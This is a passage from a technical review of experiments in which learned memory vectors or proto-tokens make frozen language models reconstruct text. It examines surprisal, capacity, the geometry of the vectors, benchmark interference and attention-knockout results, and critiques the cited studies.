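Progressive cramming gives the model the true preceding text, which it doesn't have in one-pass reconstruction, so the correlation may not hold there. The one-pass search also fits all the tokens together, so it gives no separate measure of how hard each one is to store. A comparable test would check whether the tokens that come out wrong are mostly the surprising ones.

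### What surprisal combines

Even a perfect correlation between surprisal and how hard tokens are to store would not show what kind of knowledge makes a token easier. A word can be predictable because it is common, because the grammar requires it, or because it fits the story, and surprisal combines all of these into one number.

Part of that number comes from word frequency. The surprisal of a word w in a context c is

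$$s(w \mid c) = s(w) - \text{PMI}(w; c)$$

where s(w) is the word's surprisal based on its frequency alone. PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is the number of bits that the context saves.

Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*, illustrate this with the phrase "The soup was seasoned with". The language model mGPT gives "salt" a surprisal of 3.0 bits in this context and "coriander" 8.6 bits. Without context, their surprisals are 14.6 and 20.1 bits, based on a standard list of word frequencies. The context therefore lowers surprisal by almost the same amount for both words, 11.7 and 11.5 bits, and "salt" is less surprising almost entirely because it is more common.

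But the division depends on how you estimate frequency. When Hopton and colleagues estimated it from text generated by mGPT itself, the context saved 16.7 bits for "salt" and 22.9 for "coriander".

Surprisal also overlaps with word frequency in Pythia, one of the model families in the test of search effort. In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) studied eight sizes of Pythia and described surprisal as "tightly intertwined with lexical frequency". Word frequency predicted people's ratings of metaphor novelty better than surprisal did.

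Grammar and meaning are just as hard to separate using surprisal. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) reports one comparison in which language models gave higher surprisal to grammatical sentences that were odd in context than to ungrammatical ones. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) calls surprisal a "causal bottleneck" because sentence structure can affect it only through the probability of the next word.

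Tarasov and colleagues controlled for position but not for frequency. They could extend their analysis by comparing the search effort with surprisal calculated from token frequency, from pairs of neighbouring tokens, and from the full language model. If the full model's surprisal predicted the effort no better than the token-pair surprisal did, low-level patterns would be enough to explain the correlation. If it predicted the effort much better, the model would have to be using more of the context.

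### Altered text

Tarasov and colleagues also tested how changes to a text affect the search. They kept the first 64 tokens of a book passage and made three altered versions of the rest by shuffling its words, replacing it with Llama-3.1-8B's own continuation, or converting it to lower case. They then ran progressive cramming on all four versions and plotted the vector's path along the two directions in which the vectors varied most.

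The four paths are the same for the shared opening and separate immediately after it. The lower-case version's path differs markedly from the original's, although both texts have the same words in the same order. Tarasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the search depends on how the text splits into tokens and how common those tokens are, rather than on its meaning.

This is weak evidence. The plot shows only one passage, and the paths would probably have separated under any of the hypotheses, because the vector has to produce different tokens after the edit. The search also starts each stage from the previous vector, so an early difference carries over into later stages.

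Distance between vectors is a poor guide to differences between texts. Tarasov and colleagues searched for the same text repeatedly from the same starting vector, changing only the learning rate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting vectors were typically about 1.5 times as far from each other as from the starting point. A fair test of meaning would need to check whether the paths for a passage and its lower-case version are further apart than the paths from repeated searches for the same passage.

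Lower-casing text makes names and the first words of sentences harder for a language model to predict, so a search that relied fully on the model's predictions would also behave differently on lower-cased text.

### Visible context

Showing the model the pages that come before a passage also makes the passage more predictable. When Tarasov and colleagues did this with SmolLM2-1.7B, capacity barely changed. The table gives the results for each amount of visible text, and its last column is the information gain divided by the capacity.

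| Visible text (tokens) | Capacity (tokens) | Information gain (bits) | Bits per stored token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 335 | 1,208 | 3.6 |
| 128 | 362 | 1,255 | 3.5 |
| 256 | 353 | 1,205 | 3.4 |
| 512 | 364 | 1,206 | 3.3 |
| 1,024 | 360 | 1,154 | 3.2 |

At first sight this counts against the use of language knowledge, since a thousand tokens of apparently helpful context make so little difference.

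But the context doesn't help much with prediction either. The number of bits per stored token, a rough measure of how surprising the target is, falls by only 4% with 128 tokens of visible text and by 11% with 1,024. If the vector always removed 1,208 bits, these savings would raise the capacity to between 348 and 377 tokens. If the vector stored tokens directly, the capacity would stay at 335. The measured average capacities are between 353 and 364 tokens, with standard errors of about 9 to 14, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two predictions.

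The design adds further uncertainty. The target starts where the visible text ends, so changing the amount of visible text also changes the target. A slightly harder stretch of the book could cancel out the benefit of the context. The visible text also sits between the memory vector and the target, so the model has to retrieve information from further back, which may be harder.

The search is a bigger problem. The version used here stops at 335 tokens for SmolLM2-1.7B without visible text, while the improved search reaches 957. If the search stops when the vector is only about a third full, a small saving in bits may barely change where it stops.

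A better experiment would use the same target every time, preceded by the correct pages, by pages from another book, or by nothing. Comparing the first two would isolate the benefit of relevant context, because the vector would be equally far from the target in both. Targets that depend heavily on earlier text, such as a passage repeating a list of names from the previous page, would make that benefit larger and easier to detect.

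### Loss temperature and the information budget

Kuratov and colleagues found a nearly constant information gain in the Llama 3 models, which suggests that a vector can store only a fixed total amount of surprisal. An experiment by Tarasov and colleagues shows that this limit also depends on the criterion for a successful search.

They changed the temperature of the loss. If $z_i$ is the list of scores that the model gives to all possible tokens at position i, the modified loss is

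$$\mathcal{L}_T = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \text{softmax}(z_i / T)_{t_i}$$

where softmax converts scores into probabilities. This is the same formula as for sampling temperature, but here it only affects the search. The model still outputs the token with the highest score, and dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change which token that is.

The temperature changes which tokens the search works on. Suppose the correct token leads its only close competitor by 2 points. At T = 1, it still adds 0.13 to the loss, so the search still works on increasing its lead. At T = 0.25, it adds only 0.0003, so the search can work mainly on tokens that are still wrong. At T = 2, it adds 0.31, so the search works more on a token that is already right.

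| Temperature | Pythia-1.4B: tokens | Pythia-1.4B: bits | Llama-3.1-8B: tokens | Llama-3.1-8B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 582 | 966 | 1,557 | 2,141 |
| 0.25 | 670 | 1,346 | 1,574 | 3,947 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 1,669 | 1,519 | 4,559 |
| 0.75 | 505 | 1,771 | 1,509 | 4,834 |
| 1 | 421 | 1,622 | 1,424 | 4,644 |
| 1.5 | 274 | 1,120 | 1,267 | 4,149 |
| 2 | 169 | 714 | 1,118 | 3,696 |

Both models store the most tokens at T = 0.25, but their information gain is highest at T = 0.75. The contrast is clearest in Pythia-1.4B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the peak in tokens may be noise, because the number of tokens stored barely changes between T = 0.1 and T = 0.75. Its information gain more than doubles over the same range.

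Changing the temperature also changes the size of the gradient, so Tarasov and colleagues repeated the runs with a correction and got nearly the same results. When they allowed up to 50,000 rounds at the three lowest temperatures, Pythia-1.4B stored up to 768 tokens but still did best at T = 0.25.

The two measures differ because a token counts as correct if the model ranks it first, while information gain also depends on how much probability the model gives it. A token with a probability of 0.3 has 1.7 bits of surprisal, but the model still outputs it correctly if no other token is more probable. At low temperatures, the search leaves many tokens in this state. Llama-3.1-8B's 1,557 tokens at T = 0.1 have about 5,100 bits of total surprisal, judging by the figures at T = 1. The vector removes only 2,141 of these bits, yet every prediction is correct given the true preceding text.

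This breaks the rule that a model reproduces a passage only if the vector can remove all of its surprisal. The rule describes searches at T = 1, where more confidence in the correct token always lowers the loss. Kuratov and colleagues' comparison of books and random words is still informative because they used the same loss for both. But their result depends on both the model and the search, so it isn't a fixed capacity of the vector.

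Information gain also depends on how wrong the model was to begin with. Tarasov and colleagues reset the layers of SmolLM2-1.7B to random weights, keeping its trained embeddings and output step. The average capacity fell from 335 tokens to 148, but the information gain rose from 1,208 bits to 4,396. That is about 30 bits per token, nearly twice the surprisal if all tokens were equally likely. The gain was this high because the reset model made confident wrong predictions, and correcting them counted as information gain.

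The reset model's capacity also varied less between passages, with a standard deviation of 8% of the average, compared with 18% for the trained model. This difference is expected if the trained model's predictions make some passages easier to store than others, although the search could also have become more consistent for another reason.

The temperature results mean that comparing books with random words at a single loss temperature isn't enough. The model already ranks fewer tokens first in random words, so a lower temperature might help books more. It might instead help random words more if it mainly lets the search focus on difficult tokens. Testing both at several temperatures would show whether the advantage of books is stable or depends on a setting that has nothing to do with language.

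## Do the learned vectors encode meaning or exact wording?

A vector that makes a model output one particular text, rather than a paraphrase, must somehow determine the exact wording. It is less clear whether the vectors are also organised by meaning, so that texts about the same thing get similar vectors.

Mezentsev and Oseledets describe two extremes for how the one-pass method could work. The proto-tokens could store the target text directly, or they could be a compressed version of some earlier passage that the target text would naturally follow. In the second case, the model would be doing something close to ordinary writing by continuing from that passage.

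### Texts with the same context

To look for traces of such an earlier passage, Mezentsev and Oseledets took 50 passages from PG-19 and generated ten continuations of each. They then searched for proto-tokens that reproduced each continuation, without the original passage in the input. For each passage, they ran the search once for nine continuations and ten times, from different random starts, for the tenth. All the texts seem to have shared one m, so the test compares e vectors.

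Cosine distance depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their lengths. By this measure, vectors for the same text were almost always closer together than vectors for different texts. Among different texts, vectors were noticeably closer if the texts continued the same passage.

That could simply be because continuations of the same passage resemble each other. A scene at sea, for example, will probably continue with more ships. Mezentsev and Oseledets therefore compared pairs of texts with the same level of similarity, using two measures. The first, TF-IDF, compares which words the texts contain and gives more weight to rare ones. The second uses MiniLM, a small network trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. On either measure, the e vectors of equally similar texts were still closer if the texts continued the same passage.

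The researchers conclude that proto-tokens "contain information beyond the information about the target sequence itself". Taken literally, this can't be right. The search has access only to the target text, the frozen model and a random starting point, so anything e reveals about the original passage must also be recoverable from the target text. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality:

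$$I(\text{passage};\, e) \le I(\text{passage};\, \text{target text})$$

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another.

A weaker reading is that e reflects features of the target text that continuations of the same passage tend to share, but that TF-IDF and MiniLM miss. These could be fairly abstract, such as the narrator's voice, or trivial, such as the first token. In the one-pass arrangement, the model predicts the first token from e alone. Continuations of a passage that breaks off in mid-sentence will often start with the same token, so their e vectors must all lead the model to predict that token. TF-IDF ignores word order and MiniLM summarises the text as a whole, so neither would pick up much of this. Even direct storage could produce the result if the texts had the same tokens in the same places.

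Another problem is that the MiniLM score is a noisy estimate of similarity. If two pairs of texts get the same score but only one pair continues the same passage, that pair is probably more similar, because the shared passage is further evidence. Mezentsev and Oseledets also appear to have matched the texts on one measure at a time, which removes less of the difference than matching on both. Dropping pairs with the same opening words would be an easy first check.

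### Paraphrases and typos

Bondarenko and colleagues took texts from Dolly, a collection of instructions and responses, and made 15 variants of each that changed the wording but kept the meaning. Nine were paraphrases written by the language model Qwen3-4B. The other six had typos, such as swapped letters or random capitals, which leave the text readable but often change how words split into tokens.

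Bondarenko and colleagues fitted e and m to each version using Llama-3.2-1B, then plotted the vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring vectors close together. The m vectors for versions of the same text cluster more clearly than the e vectors do. The researchers take this as a sign that m encodes more of the meaning, but add that e may simply vary more between equally good solutions.

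In the test that found that e reflects a text's context, the texts shared m, so only e could hold information specific to each text. This may explain why that finding seems to conflict with this one. Bondarenko and colleagues also found that the weak semantic structure in e was clearer when texts shared m.

The evidence for clustering is visual. The paper does not report how often a vector's nearest neighbour belongs to a paraphrase of the same text, and t-SNE can make clusters look more distinct than they are. Even real clusters would not show that the vectors encode meaning, because they could result from shared words or similar length. A paraphrase of a question about volcanoes will probably still contain the word "volcano" and be about as long as the original. Length might affect m because m has to work at more positions in a longer text. Bondarenko and colleagues did not control for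 shared words or length.

Each search also stopped at 90% accuracy or after 2,000 rounds, whereas the capacity experiments required 99% and allowed 5,000 rounds. At 90%, five tokens in a 50-token text can be wrong. The typo tool made between one and five changes per sentence, so a vector that reproduced the original perfectly could sometimes count as a solution for the misspelt copy. A vector that meets the 90% threshold may therefore not encode the tokens that distinguish one version from another.

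A similar experiment on grammar used seven classes of sentence, including questions, commands and complex sentences. Bondarenko and colleagues say the proto-tokens seem to encode information "correlated with syntactic structure" and suggest that e may carry more of it than m. They give no measurements for this and leave a detailed study to future work. Tokens could again explain any such correlation, since questions end in question marks and complex sentences tend to be longer.

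They also added random noise to e, ranging from 5% to 100% of e's length. Accuracy fell as the noise increased, and four types of noise had similar effects. If e encoded meaning smoothly, a little noise should produce near-synonyms, such as "boat" for "ship". Accuracy can't show whether this happened because it counts "boat" and "gravel" as equally wrong, so it would be more informative to look at the wrong tokens themselves.

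### Imposing meaning on e

Since e showed little semantic structure by itself, Bondarenko and colleagues tried to add some. They used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a network that represents a text's meaning as a vector, to compute a "teacher" vector t for each text. In the first attempt, the search started with e equal to t and included a penalty for moving away:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(e, t)\big)$$

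With λ at 0.02, most reconstructions still succeeded, but the cosine similarity between e and t fell from 1 to near zero. With λ at 0.5, the final similarity was higher, but reconstruction was much less accurate.

The failure is weak evidence about whether e can encode meaning. The two networks learned their vector spaces separately, so a direction that represents a topic in one has no particular significance in the other. Forcing e to match t therefore means matching a vector that is more or less arbitrary to Llama.

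The second attempt avoided this by matching only the similarities between texts. If the teacher vectors for two texts are close, their e vectors should be close too, wherever they are in the space:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{B(B-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \big(\cos(e_i, e_j) - \cos(t_i, t_j)\big)^2$$

B is the number of texts in a batch. With this penalty, similarities between e vectors correlated much better with similarities between teacher vectors, and reconstruction remained accurate.

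These similarities were easy to match, though, because each batch of six texts had only 15 of them, while the six e vectors contain 12,288 adjustable numbers. The method might have worked equally well with the teacher vectors assigned to the wrong texts, which would have been a useful control. So e can hold information about meaning alongside whatever it needs for reconstruction, but this doesn't mean that reconstruction normally uses that information.

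### Many vectors for one text

Many different vectors reproduce the same text, so the search can arrive at different ones. Kuratov and colleagues used Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B to fit memory vectors to passages from government reports, repeating the process from different random starts. Two vectors for the same passage almost never had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and these similarities overlapped substantially with those between vectors for different passages.

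They also took 32 vectors for one passage and tested points on the straight lines between them. Every line they examined included points where the model made errors, so averaging two good vectors does not reliably produce another good one.

Mezentsev and Oseledets got the same result for the one-pass method, with ten solutions for each of five texts. They then tried curves:

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2 p_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\pi + t^2 p_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

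Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are two solutions for the same text, and π is a third point that determines how the curve bends. They adjusted π by gradient descent to lower the average loss along the curve. They report on their poster that a curve with perfect accuracy can connect each pair.

Mezentsev and Oseledets call the paths "nearly linear", and the longest curve was 1.2 times as long as the corresponding straight line. Their description is a little generous, because the midpoint of a symmetrical curve of this length is about 30% of the line's length away from the line.

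They see the connected solutions as a promising sign that a network could learn to compute proto-tokens directly, and contrast them with the apparently disconnected solutions in token-by-token reconstruction. But Kuratov and colleagues tested only straight lines, which fail in both settings, so curves might connect memory vectors too. Connected solutions also aren't specific to language. The curve-fitting method comes from computer vision research, where it connects different solutions to the same training problem.

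Tarasov and colleagues repeatedly searched for memory vectors for the same text in each of four models, changing only the learning rate. The first column of figures gives the distance between the resulting vectors as a multiple of their average distance from the common start. The second gives the cosine similarity between the directions in which they moved.

| Model | Relative distance between solutions | Similarity of direction |
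|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.49 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.61 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.63 | 0.04 |

All these solutions reproduce their text perfectly, and their information gains typically differ by only 1% or 2%. Yet in every model, the solutions are further from each other than from their starting points.

The distances make the solutions look slightly more unrelated than they are. The distance between the endpoints of two moves at right angles is 1.41 times their average length if the moves are equally long, but approaches twice the average if one is much longer. The vector moved 15 to 43 times as far at the highest learning rate as at the lowest. Similarity of direction doesn't depend on length. It would typically be within about 0.02 of zero for unrelated directions in spaces of this size, and the measured values are larger, so the solutions have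 a small component in common.

That component may be unrelated to the particular text. It could come from the shared starting point, or from a direction that helps the model reproduce any text. Fitting vectors to different texts from the same start would show how much of it is specific to the text. Tarasov and colleagues did not test independent starts, but they expect these would scatter the solutions even more. Kuratov and colleagues used independent starts on a different model, and their results are consistent with that expectation.

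The solutions are widely scattered, but each one tolerates little error if the text is long. Tarasov and colleagues took a flat slice through the space along the search's path and measured the share of it where accuracy was above 90%. This share shrank about a hundredfold between the start of the search and the longest text the vector could hold. How much noise a vector tolerates therefore probably depends heavily on how full it is.

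### A shared subspace

Tarasov and colleagues found that, as the target text grows, 30 to 100 directions account for 99% of the vector's movement during the search, in spaces of 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions. At first sight, this suggests that even scattered vectors could have a common organisation if they all used the same limited set of directions.

However, a random walk also stays mostly within a few directions, because each position is the previous one plus a step. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the real path needs 33 directions and a random walk with the same step sizes needs 41; for Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers are 83 and 51. So a small number of directions is not evidence of a compact code for language. The count also describes one search path, not the full set of vectors that would work.

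Tarasov and colleagues tested the idea of a common code more directly. In their improved search, a matrix W and an offset b convert a list of 256 numbers, z, into the memory vector:

$$v = Wz + b$$

Normally each passage has its own W, b and z. In this test, 50 book passages shared W and b, and only z differed. The researchers then froze W and b and searched for a z for each of 50 new passages from the same collection.

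| W and b | Tokens reconstructed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to each passage separately | 957 | 3,271 |
| Fitted to 50 passages together | 742 | 2,566 |
| Fitted to 50 passages, then used on 50 new ones | 8.7 | 36 |

The 742 tokens are not proof that the passages share a code, because any 50 vectors fit into a subspace of at most 49 dimensions. A 256-dimensional subspace can therefore contain solutions for 50 passages even if those solutions are unrelated. The matrix also has 524,288 adjustable numbers, more than 10,000 per passage, so the matrix itself can hold much of the information about the passages.

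Capacity fell to about nine tokens on new passages from the same books collection. If the directions in W represented topics, grammar or style, they should have been of some use for those passages. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the useful subspace is specific to each sample.

The test doesn't rule out a common code altogether. Fifty passages are a small sample for learning one, and the search didn't optimize W to work on other texts. A frozen random matrix would have been a helpful comparison. Tarasov and colleagues suggest that solutions are so dense that even a random subspace of this kind would contain some. This is hard to reconcile with the failure on new passages, unless the solutions exist and the search couldn't find them.

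### What follows from having many solutions

Sentence embedding models such as MiniLM always map the same text to the same vector, and they map texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors. Memory vectors don't work this way. Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors' scattered structure may make them "less useful as representations".

But the scatter counts just as much against the idea that a vector's position represents exact wording, because all the solutions for a text produce the same words. A direct list of tokens could have many equivalent encodings, and so could a code that relied on the model's knowledge of language. The number of solutions therefore doesn't favour any of the three hypotheses, but it does mean that much of a vector's position depends on the search's starting point and path rather than on the text.

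The distances that Mezentsev and Oseledets measured suggest that part of e depends on the text, at least when texts share m, and this part could still reflect meaning. To test this, researchers could fit vectors to each text from many random starts and average them to cancel most of the arbitrary variation. They could then compare the distance between paraphrases that have few words in common with the distance between texts that use nearly the same words but differ in meaning, such as "the dog chased the postman" and "the postman chased the dog". The paraphrases should be closer together than the reversed sentences if the vectors encode meaning, and farther apart if they mainly encode wording.

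Neither Mezentsev and Oseledets nor Bondarenko and colleagues ran such a comparison, and shared words, openings or lengths could explain most of the similarities they found. Distances between input vectors may also fail to reflect similarities that emerge later, because every layer of the network transforms its input. Two distant vectors for the same text, or the vectors for two paraphrases, might lead to similar internal states partway through the model.

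## Can the model use what the vectors hold, and which layers decode it?

A vector that makes a model reproduce a passage may not help it answer questions about that passage. If a vector conveyed the meaning of a story about a lost dog, a model given the vector and the question "What did the family lose?" should answer as it would if given the story's text. Reconstruction doesn't test this, because the model only has to produce the story's words in order.

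*On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026), a study of learned vectors that summarise networks of facts, makes the same distinction: "Recoverability does not imply use." A separate program may be able to extract information from a vector even if the language model does not use it.

### Benchmarks with the text still present

Tarasov and colleagues tested memory vectors on two standard benchmarks. HellaSwag describes an everyday situation and offers four possible endings, and ARC-Easy asks school science questions. The model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability per token, and guessing scores 25%. For each question, the researchers fitted a vector to the question's text and placed it in front of that text, so the model still had all the information it needed in ordinary words.

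| Model | HellaSwag, text only | HellaSwag, vector and text | ARC-Easy, text only | ARC-Easy, vector and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 44.0% | 37.6% | 53.1% | 49.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 53.6% | 37.0% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 40.8% | 63.5% | 43.3% |

The scores with a vector include only questions whose text the model reproduced without error under teacher forcing (at least 95% of them), so failed reconstruction can't explain the drop. Llama-3.1-8B loses more than half of its lead over guessing on both benchmarks, though Tarasov and colleagues call the drop moderate.

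The scoring probably exaggerates the drop a little. The paper describes scoring the answer alone, but the published figures seem to average surprisal over the question and answer together. In a separate analysis of SmolLM2-1.7B without a vector, averaging over both gives 68.7% on ARC-Easy, close to the 67.3% in the table, while scoring the answer alone gives 53.9%. The vector makes the question's tokens almost certain, so the average favours short answers regardless of their meaning. When only the answers are scored, the vector lowers SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy on HellaSwag from 53.3% to 40.7%, a loss of 13 points instead of 16, so the scoring accounts for only a small part of the drop.

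The results show that the vector interferes with the model's use of the text. Because the model already had the text, we can't tell from these results whether the vector conveys any meaning of its own.

### Benchmarks without the text

When the vector replaces the text in the same analysis, SmolLM2-1.7B scores 34.6% on HellaSwag, 30.9% on ARC-Easy and 22.9% on the harder ARC-Challenge. With the text and no vector, it scores 53.3%, 53.9% and 40.3%.

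Even the 34.6% may have little to do with the vector. Some endings are more natural English than others regardless of context, so a model can score above 25% without knowing the situation. Tarasov and colleagues don't report a run with neither text nor vector, which would show how far above 25% the model scores this way. They also tested the condition that gave 34.6% on only one small model.

A further test used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Five worked examples came before each of 512 questions, and the model had to write its answer. One version used a vector fitted to the examples only, another used a vector fitted to the whole prompt, including the question, and a third used a random vector as a control.

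| Model | No vector | Vector for the examples | Vector for the whole prompt | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2% | 48.1% | 0% | 62.7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.1% | 56.1% | 0% | 59.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 28.2% | 21.3% | 4.8% | 27.0% |

Given a vector for the whole prompt, the first three models never wrote an answer the scoring program could recognise. A random vector does little harm, so Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the fitted vector caused this failure, rather than unfamiliar input in general.

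That comparison is fair only if the prompt's text was also present in the collapsed runs. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.7% with the random vector, so the text must have been present there. But the paper says that models can still generate answers "when uncompressed tokens follow the compression embedding", which suggests that no text followed the vector when it encoded the whole prompt. If so, successful reconstruction would score zero, because the search fitted the vector to make the model output the prompt's first word next, and the model would then recite the prompt instead of answering it.

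The results for the examples are easier to interpret, because the model could read the question itself. The fitted vector lowers Llama-3.1-8B's score by 15 points, compared with half a point for a random vector. For SmolLM2-1.7B, both vectors lower the score by about the same amount.

In a small study, Tarasov and colleagues fitted a vector to 32 tokens from each of 16 book passages and had SmolLM2-1.7B write 64 tokens from the vector alone, so that the second half continued the passage. A second language model rated the opening as adequately restored in 15 cases, and the continuation as coherent in 8 and relevant in 10. The researchers did not compare these with continuations of the original text, which a model this small would also sometimes get wrong. But the model can evidently make some use of the content once it has written the passage out and has that text as input.

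### Blocking attention to the vector

Tarasov and colleagues used attention knockout to find where in the network the vector has its effects. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) explains that attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. If the positions that hold the text are blocked from attending to the vector in some layer, they can't get information from it there.

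An attention head first computes a raw score for each position it can draw on, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Knockout sets the vector's raw score to minus infinity, which makes its share zero. The other shares grow in proportion:

$$a'_j = \frac{a_j}{1 - a_{\text{[mem]}}}$$

If the vector had 40% of the attention and two words had 30% each, blocking the vector would give the words 50% each. The network still processes the vector's own position as usual, so the words can attend to it in any layer that isn't blocked.

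Tarasov and colleagues blocked the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then cumulatively from the first layer up and from the last layer down. Each time, they measured reconstruction under teacher forcing, and accuracy on 512 HellaSwag questions with the text present.

Blocking one of the earliest layers sharply reduced reconstruction accuracy but left HellaSwag accuracy unchanged or slightly higher. Blocking a single late layer had little effect on either. Blocking more and more layers, starting from the first, brought HellaSwag accuracy back to normal after the first several layers, while reconstruction failed. When blocking started from the last layer instead, HellaSwag accuracy stayed low until the early layers were blocked too. Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B followed the same pattern.

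Blocking every layer is almost the same as removing the vector, so HellaSwag accuracy had to recover as more layers were blocked. But it recovered early enough to show that the harm, like the reconstruction, depends on the text's positions reading the vector in the first few layers.

Knockout shows which layers read information from the vector, but later layers could still do much of the decoding that turns it into words. Once a position has read the information, it can carry it up through the remaining layers without attending to the vector again.

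The experiment also doesn't include blocking other connections in the same layers, a control that *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) uses when applying knockout to a different task. The search fitted the vector to an intact network, so perhaps any disturbance to the early layers would ruin reconstruction. Blocking attention to the passage's first word, for example, would test this. General damage doesn't explain the HellaSwag results well, though, because the blocking improved accuracy there.

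### Attention concentration

Before the knockout experiment, the large share of attention that the vector receives was an obvious possible cause of the harm. The table compares this share, averaged over layers, with the share that the marker at the start of an ordinary text receives.

| Model | Attention to the vector | Attention to the start marker in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 71% |
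| Pythia-1.4B | 37% | 24% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 50% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8% | 61% |

In Pythia and SmolLM2, the layers that attend most to the vector are largely the ones that normally attend most to the start marker. The vector seems to replace the marker as a sink for spare attention. This overlap is much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B and almost absent in Gemma-3-4B.

The layers that attend most to the vector are late ones, where blocking that attention has little effect. Tarasov and colleagues therefore call the concentration of attention a symptom of the vector's presence, not the cause of the harm. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) notes that knockout redistributes the blocked attention to other positions. It therefore disturbs these late layers most, so its small effect there strengthens their case.

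Attention is also a poor measure of how much information the vector supplies. The concentration appears whether the passage has 32 tokens or 512. When Tarasov and colleagues removed the start marker from Llama-3.1-8B's input, the vector's share of attention halved to 19%, but average capacity rose from 1,064 tokens to 1,412. The rise may be due to chance, since the unmodified method averaged 1,438 tokens on a larger set of passages. Still, there is no sign that less attention reduced capacity.

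### What shallow models can decode

Models cut to their first layer and briefly retrained can still reproduce a short passage from a vector, which might suggest that reconstruction depends on low-level patterns. To judge this, we need to know how well the shortened models predict text. Tarasov and colleagues don't report this directly, but we can estimate the surprisal per token by dividing information gain by capacity. The estimate is slightly too low because a little surprisal remains even with the vector.

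| Model | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 6.2 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.6 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.6 | – | 3.1 |

Predicting a novel's tokens from their frequencies alone would leave perhaps 9 or 10 bits of uncertainty per token, so even the one-layer models get a good deal of help from the preceding words. They could have learned to use those words during the "short" retraining, which used about 1.3 billion tokens for most models and three times as many for Llama-3.1-8B. A single layer probably learned common phrases and other local patterns, which appear to be enough to reconstruct a paragraph token by token. But the full models predict text much better, and the test gives no evidence that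 they ignore these predictions during reconstruction.

The estimates also help separate prediction from decoding. The full Llama-3.1-8B has 15 times the capacity of its one-layer version. Better prediction accounts for a factor of only about 1.8, and the remaining factor of 8 comes from removing more bits with a vector of the same size. Most of the benefit of depth in this model therefore seems to come from decoding, which might have little to do with language.

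Badly damaged models provide further evidence that reconstruction doesn't require good predictions. Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first two and last two layers of SmolLM2-1.7B, without retraining it. Its information gain was about 19 bits per token, so without the vector its predictions were worse than treating every token as equally likely. It still reproduced 271 tokens, four-fifths as many as the full model with the same search. Some of those 19 bits may come from the vector pushing the damaged model back towards producing ordinary text, rather than from information about the particular passage.

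In another test, they replaced the input embeddings of SmolLM2-1.7B with random ones. The model could still tell words apart, but the embeddings no longer carried anything it had learned about them. Capacity fell by only about half, from 335 tokens to 174, even though the preceding text was now nearly meaningless to the model. Randomising the output step, which converts internal states into scores for each token, left a capacity of only 34 tokens. Reconstruction thus depends heavily on some of what the model learned in training, but less on understanding the preceding words.

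The last layers of the network can also decode a vector if they are retrained in the same way as the first. The last four layers of Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 330 tokens, compared with 400 for the first four. So the intact model's reliance on early layers in the knockout experiment doesn't mean that only those layers can read a vector.

### Is it "brittle steering"?

Tarasov and colleagues conclude that a vector can make the model reconstruct text perfectly through "brittle steering", which pushes the model towards one exact output without giving it information it can use flexibly. On their conference slides, they make the stronger claim that such a vector "stores nothing the model can use".

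The benchmarks support the weaker version of the claim for the models tested. The vectors interfere with ordinary reading, and in the one clear test of replacing text with a vector, the vector was a very poor substitute. But the model does use the stored information to write the passage, and a program could then remove the vector and let the model read what it wrote, so "nothing" is too strong.

The paper also gives "attention capture" as an example of how the steering might work. Its knockout results make that unlikely, at least in the late layers where attention to the vector is greatest. Steering through the early layers fits the results better, but that only describes where the effect begins and doesn't explain the code.

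Even if a vector is useless for other tasks, decoding it may still require language knowledge. In arithmetic coding with a language model, for example, decompressing a file requires the model's predictions for every token, but the same model couldn't answer questions about the text if given the file's bits as a prompt. A memory vector could likewise consist of corrections to the model's predictions, which would be useful only at the right point in the right passage. This would explain why surprising tokens take more effort to store.

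The search method is another reason to expect poor results on other tasks. During the search, only the passage itself ever follows the vector, so the loss doesn't measure whether the vector helps with a question or disrupts whatever comes after the passage.

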